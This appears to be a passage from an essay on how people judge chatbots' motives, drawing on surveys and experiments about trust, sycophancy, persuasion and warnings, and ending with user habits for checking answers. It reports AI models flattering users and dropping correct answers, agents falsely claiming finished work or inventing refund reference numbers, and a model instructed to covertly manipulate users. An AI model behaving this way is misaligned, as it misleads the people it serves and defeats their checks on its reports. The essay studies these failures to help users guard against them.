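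The people who give the ratings generally bear much less of the responsibility. A customer who gives a thumbs-up to a false confirmation is its victim. Paid annotators work with the instructions, time limits and evidence that the company gives them. Williams and colleagues mention an exception: users who deliberately reward harmful behaviour to encourage it. They add that a chatbot that remembers its users might learn such behaviour from one person's feedback, perhaps without that person meaning to teach it, and show it only to them.

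Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to "hallucination" partly because the word obscures who is to blame when a chatbot's answers are wrong. "Motive" could also obscure this if it made the model seem solely to blame. Even strong evidence that a model pursues approval would not relieve its developer of responsibility, just as a dog's owner is still responsible for a dog that has its own aims. The developer chose the reward, decided what the raters could see, and decided whether the finished model was fit to release.

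## What people assume about a chatbot's motives

Few users know how developers trained their chatbot. They decide how far to trust it partly by using a folk model, the everyday picture people use to predict and judge what a chatbot says. One such model includes the belief that a chatbot has no motive to lie. A folk model can be wrong about what happens inside a program and still lead people to check the answers that need checking, so its value depends on how well it predicts what chatbots do.

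### How common the belief is

No survey seems to have asked the public directly whether a chatbot has a motive to lie. The closest question comes from a September 2025 US survey, reported in Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*. Of those who answered, 47% said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has no intentions, 37% said it probably or definitely does, and 16% were unsure.

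Verasight presents these as the views of Americans, but only 353 of the survey's 1,519 participants answered the question. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI for mental health feel little attachment* covers another question with 353 respondents and describes them as people who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. If these are the same people, they may see more of a mind in a chatbot than most Americans do. Someone can also believe that an assistant has intentions and trust it completely, if they think it means well.

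In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 36% of "AI companion users" agreed that AI cares about their well-being. The center puts this group at 27% of adult internet users, so companion users who believe this make up about a tenth of adults online.

Other evidence is less direct. Most participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, described chatbots as code or machinery, yet on average they also credited them with moderate agency. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a finding that people consider algorithms' decisions less driven by bad intentions or self-interest than human ones. The TechRadar article *Is ChatGPT lying to you?* dismisses the suggestion that AI tools have hidden motives or desires, saying, "Logically, we know that isn't true."

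People tend to assume that a machine follows fixed rules and has no feelings or interests of its own, so they expect it to be more objective than a person. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls this the machine heuristic. It works for a cash machine but fails for a model that has gone through reward training, because the model's answers can lean towards what other people approved of during training, even if the model has no interests.

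People do not always assume that a chatbot is more objective than a person. In an experiment published in 2026, researchers in Germany showed 1,059 people the same advice about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed either to a chatbot or to a scientist. Participants considered the scientist more objective and rated the scientist as more trustworthy on average (5.64 out of 7, compared with 5.11 for the chatbot). The researchers had expected the chatbot to seem more objective and therefore more trustworthy. Differences in perceived objectivity accounted for more than half of the gap in trustworthiness.

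A chatbot might have done better in a comparison with a salesperson or a politician than with a scientist. But KFF's *Health Misinformation Tracking Poll* also gives little sign that people generally trust machines to be neutral. While 54% of adults had at least a fair amount of trust in chatbots for practical tasks, only 29% did for health information and 19% for politics. If people thought chatbots had no agenda, they should especially welcome them as a source on politics, though they may also doubt how much chatbots know about it.

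Many people believe that chatbots have no motives, but the evidence does not show that most people do, or that those who hold this belief trust chatbots more than they trust other people.

### Whether people think a machine can lie

In arguing that AI systems cannot lie, Hendler assumes that they cannot have intentions. Many people do not share that assumption, at least about a fictional robot. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave 333 Americans a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that the manager is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot.

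When the manager was in her office, 92% of participants said Ken had lied, whether he was a person or a robot. In another version, she had left without Ken's knowledge, which made his statement true by accident. In that version, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

The story made it easy to see the robot as a liar because it described the robot's thoughts and its ability to make its own decisions. Chatbot users aren't given this information. Kneer therefore shows that most people accept that a machine could lie, but not that they suspect ChatGPT of lying.

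Kneer also worried that people who blame a machine may go too easy on the humans behind it, but actual users seem to do this less than one might fear. In *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 220 people in the UK and the US who had received misleading answers from ChatGPT. About 50% held its designers responsible, 21% ChatGPT itself and 10% its users. The most common complaints were oversimplified and outdated answers, so few respondents may have had anything like a lie in mind. Afterwards, 54% used ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Only 9% said they always checked its answers.

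### What happens when people hear about a motive

Researchers can change what people believe about a chatbot without changing the chatbot itself. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 310 people try a mental health companion for about half an hour. They told one group that the companion cared about its users, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to manipulate them.

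MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people who were told a chatbot companion was caring came to see it that way. Of those told it had no motives, 79% saw it as neutral, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative believed it. Every group was given a description, so the experiment does not show what people assume when they are told nothing.

The introductions also affected the conversations. People who thought the companion cared wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly, while suspicion had the opposite effect. So a belief about a chatbot's motives can produce some of the evidence for it. The effects were stronger with GPT-3, a language model, than with ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

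Perceived neutrality may not be why chatbots are good at changing people's minds. In an experiment described in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), all the participants talked with GPT-4o about a false or unsupported political belief, but the researchers told them that they were talking to a human expert, a layperson or ChatGPT. The conversations made people less certain, and 29% switched from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one. The expert label increased the effect. The ChatGPT label did not, although it should have if people were persuaded because they saw ChatGPT as neutral.

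Suspicion of bias, however, does make a chatbot less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the consensus among economists. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from that party.

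Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. The share of people who gave up the misconception altogether was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the stronger one. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so they had not lost interest in the conversation.

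Together, the two experiments suggest that people give a chatbot no special credit for neutrality but trust it less once they suspect it of taking sides. The warning has to be specific, though. A notice that ChatGPT might have an unspecified bias weakened persuasion less than the partisan warnings did. The German researchers also tested a general disclaimer about a chatbot's unknown data sources on 508 people and found no meaningful effect on trust. More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered the disclaimer.

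ChatGPT was right in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, so the warning left about 12 more people per hundred with a mistaken belief. A warning helps much more when the chatbot has a hidden aim. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, instructed a Gemini model to steer people towards harmful conclusions while appearing to advise them, for example by nudging someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, about half of the 488 participants began to see warnings in the chat window that identified manipulative passages and explained the tactic and hidden aim behind each. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less in the intended direction.

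That result depended on information users never have, because the interface identified the tactics from the plan the model had written before each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. Every participant also faced a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment could not measure how much good advice people would reject after such warnings.

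Suppose a chatbot convinces 80 people of something true and 20 people of something false. A warning that makes people a quarter less likely to believe anything it tells them would stop 5 people from believing a falsehood and 20 from believing a truth. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a warning does more good than harm only if the percentage drop in belief is more than four times as large for the falsehoods as for the truths. General distrust lowers belief in both by the same percentage, so people need to know which answers to distrust.

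### Five folk models compared

A good folk model should predict four behaviours that experiments have found in language models. They often lean towards the user's stated opinion, and they guess confidently. As agents, they sometimes report unfinished work as done. They also correct many errors, including ones the user would rather not hear about. The table shows how well five familiar folk models predict each behaviour.

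| Picture of the chatbot | Agrees with a stated opinion | Guesses confidently | Falsely reports finished work | Corrects many errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fallible reference book | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Liar | If it gains by it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Salesperson | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it helps the sale |
| Adviser who wants to be liked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

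Thinking of a chatbot as a calculator is the purest form of the machine heuristic. A calculator gives everyone the same answer, so a person who thinks this way will treat the chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation, even after telling it what they hoped to hear.

Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a fallible reference book expects mistakes and will check an obscure date elsewhere. OpenAI's notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" encourages this view, which works well for plain errors. But a book's mistakes do not depend on who is reading, so the view gives users no reason to be more careful when they like an answer. They might check the date of a battle but accept praise for their business plan.

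Willison's preferred warning, that ChatGPT will lie, at least makes people check. But if they take it literally, it also leads them to reject sound corrections, as many of the participants who read about political bias seem to have done. They might also check by objecting to an answer and treating the model's retreat as a confession, since a liar knows the truth and may admit it under pressure. This is a bad test because models also retreat from correct answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

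Comparing a chatbot to a salesperson gives a better idea of which way its errors will lean. Customers expect a salesperson to exaggerate the good points and leave out the bad ones, much as Liang and colleagues' shop assistant learned to do. But customers also expect something to be for sale, so a user who asks for an opinion on a quarrel with a friend, and sees no product, may stop being careful. A sycophantic model also differs from a salesperson in that it tends to support whatever the user already favours rather than push a particular product.

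An adviser who wants to be liked will side with the client, guess rather than admit ignorance, and prefer to say that the job is done. People who think of a chatbot as this kind of adviser would therefore expect all three kinds of misleading answer when one answer would be more welcome than another. They would also expect some accurate corrections, since clients also like advisers who are right, but probably too few. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correcting the user on most prompts.

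The picture can still mislead, because people expect someone who wants to be liked to be charming. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Participants grew sceptical when a chatbot both complimented them and changed its position to agree with them, but they often found it more authentic when it changed its position in a neutral tone. Beginners may miss even strong sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and most did not notice the difference. One who noticed that the more sycophantic one "just validated my ideas" wondered whether the prompts were to blame.

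The wish to be liked is also the least certain part of this account. The models that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested followed users' false claims about equally often whether or not the user would see the answer. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) proposes that AI literacy courses describe language models as complacent rather than sycophantic. A complacent model lets mistakes pass without wanting anything from the user. That description fits Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's result better, but gives users less reason to expect invented good news. Neither word suits a model like Claude Opus 5, which was reluctant to change its answer even when that answer was wrong.

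The adviser is the most helpful of the five pictures for everyday use, as long as people remember that this adviser also makes ordinary mistakes. They can use the picture to predict a chatbot's answers without believing that the chatbot feels anything.

### The company's interests

Many users attribute the motive to the company instead of the model. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Many of the people who tried to explain ChatGPT's sycophancy thought OpenAI had designed the behavior to keep them engaged. Others blamed users for inviting or rewarding it. By a rough keyword count, only about 0.05% of the discussion attributed the sycophancy to RLHF.

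A company's interests can affect a chatbot's answers through the training reward. Meta, for example, trained a model partly on predicted "Love" reactions, which tended to correlate with users returning. A company can also influence answers through instructions, such as when a shop tells its chatbot to recommend the shop's own brand. The chatbot may then mislead customers even if nothing in its training favoured doing so. If a company only sells advertising space next to text the model would have written anyway, its interests may not affect the answers at all.

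The model's tendencies can also go against the company's interests. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and a firm that sells coding agents gains little when its agents falsely report that their code works. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer may get the same flattery, although no company profits from the conversation.

Users therefore have two separate things to consider. One is who provides the chatbot and what that company wants them to do, which matters most for purchases, subscriptions and time spent. The other is which answer would have pleased someone in their position, which matters even if the company has no stake in the subject. Confusing the two can leave users with false beliefs. The picture of Altman with a politician was not evidence of whether ChatGPT's economics was sound, but it was part of the warning that led more participants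 to keep a mistaken belief.

### Habits that follow

If the main risk is that models agree with their users, the simplest precaution is for users to ask without revealing the answer they favour. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's tests support this, because models sometimes changed an otherwise correct answer when a user made a false claim. Anthropic also recommends wording questions neutrally, rephrasing them, starting a new conversation, checking other sources and talking to someone trustworthy.

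Neutral wording can leave out useful information. One Reddit user quoted by Noshin and colleagues used to ask whether bananas were an allergen, adding "I feel unwell after having it", and now asks about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general. The new question leaves out the user's suspicion, but also the symptom, which a doctor would most want to know. It is better to say what one ate, what happened and how soon, without adding a conclusion.

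A user can describe a dispute from the other person's side in a new conversation and see whether the verdict changes. It makes sense to turn off memory first, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user can make a model more agreeable. A user can also present a piece of their own work as someone else's. Some of the Reddit users had already tried posing as another person to see whether ChatGPT would change sides.

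Many users give a model standing instructions to be critical, which can make it resist valid corrections. Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor test because a model may abandon a right answer as easily as a wrong one. Asking what evidence would settle the question gives the user something to check outside the conversation.

These recommendations are based on how models respond to different prompts. No experiment seems to have taught the recommended habits to ordinary users and measured whether their beliefs became more accurate. Noshin and colleagues recorded what people say they do but did not test whether it works. A fair trial would need a chatbot that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that researchers could count how often people rejected true claims as well as false ones.

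When an agent reports that it has finished a job, users should check the result. They can confirm a refund on the bank statement or in the shop's records, and they can test a program by running it themselves. Advani's agents seldom claimed success falsely in tasks where the customer could see the state of the system, and such a customer would be hard to fool anyway.

Showing the conversation to a second chatbot is a weak substitute, because a confident closing message can sway it, as happened with Advani's AI judges. Asking the agent for proof helps only if the proof comes from a source the agent cannot write to. An agent that falsely claims to have issued a refund can also invent a reference number, and the customer will find out only by giving that number to the airline.
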